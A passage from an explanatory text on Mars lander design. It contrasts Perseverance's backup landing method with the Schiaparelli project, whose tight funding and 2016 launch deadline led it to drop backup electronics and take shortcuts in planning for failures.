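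A Mars lander has no equally cautious option, because releasing the parachute too early or keeping it too long can be fatal. Designers can include a less accurate landing method in case a sensor fails, as Perseverance's designers did, but it has to be ready before launch. Schiaparelli's project was short of money throughout and dropped its backup electronics during development. Launch opportunities to Mars come only every 26 months, and the inquiry found that pressure to meet the 2016 date had encouraged shortcuts in planning for failures.
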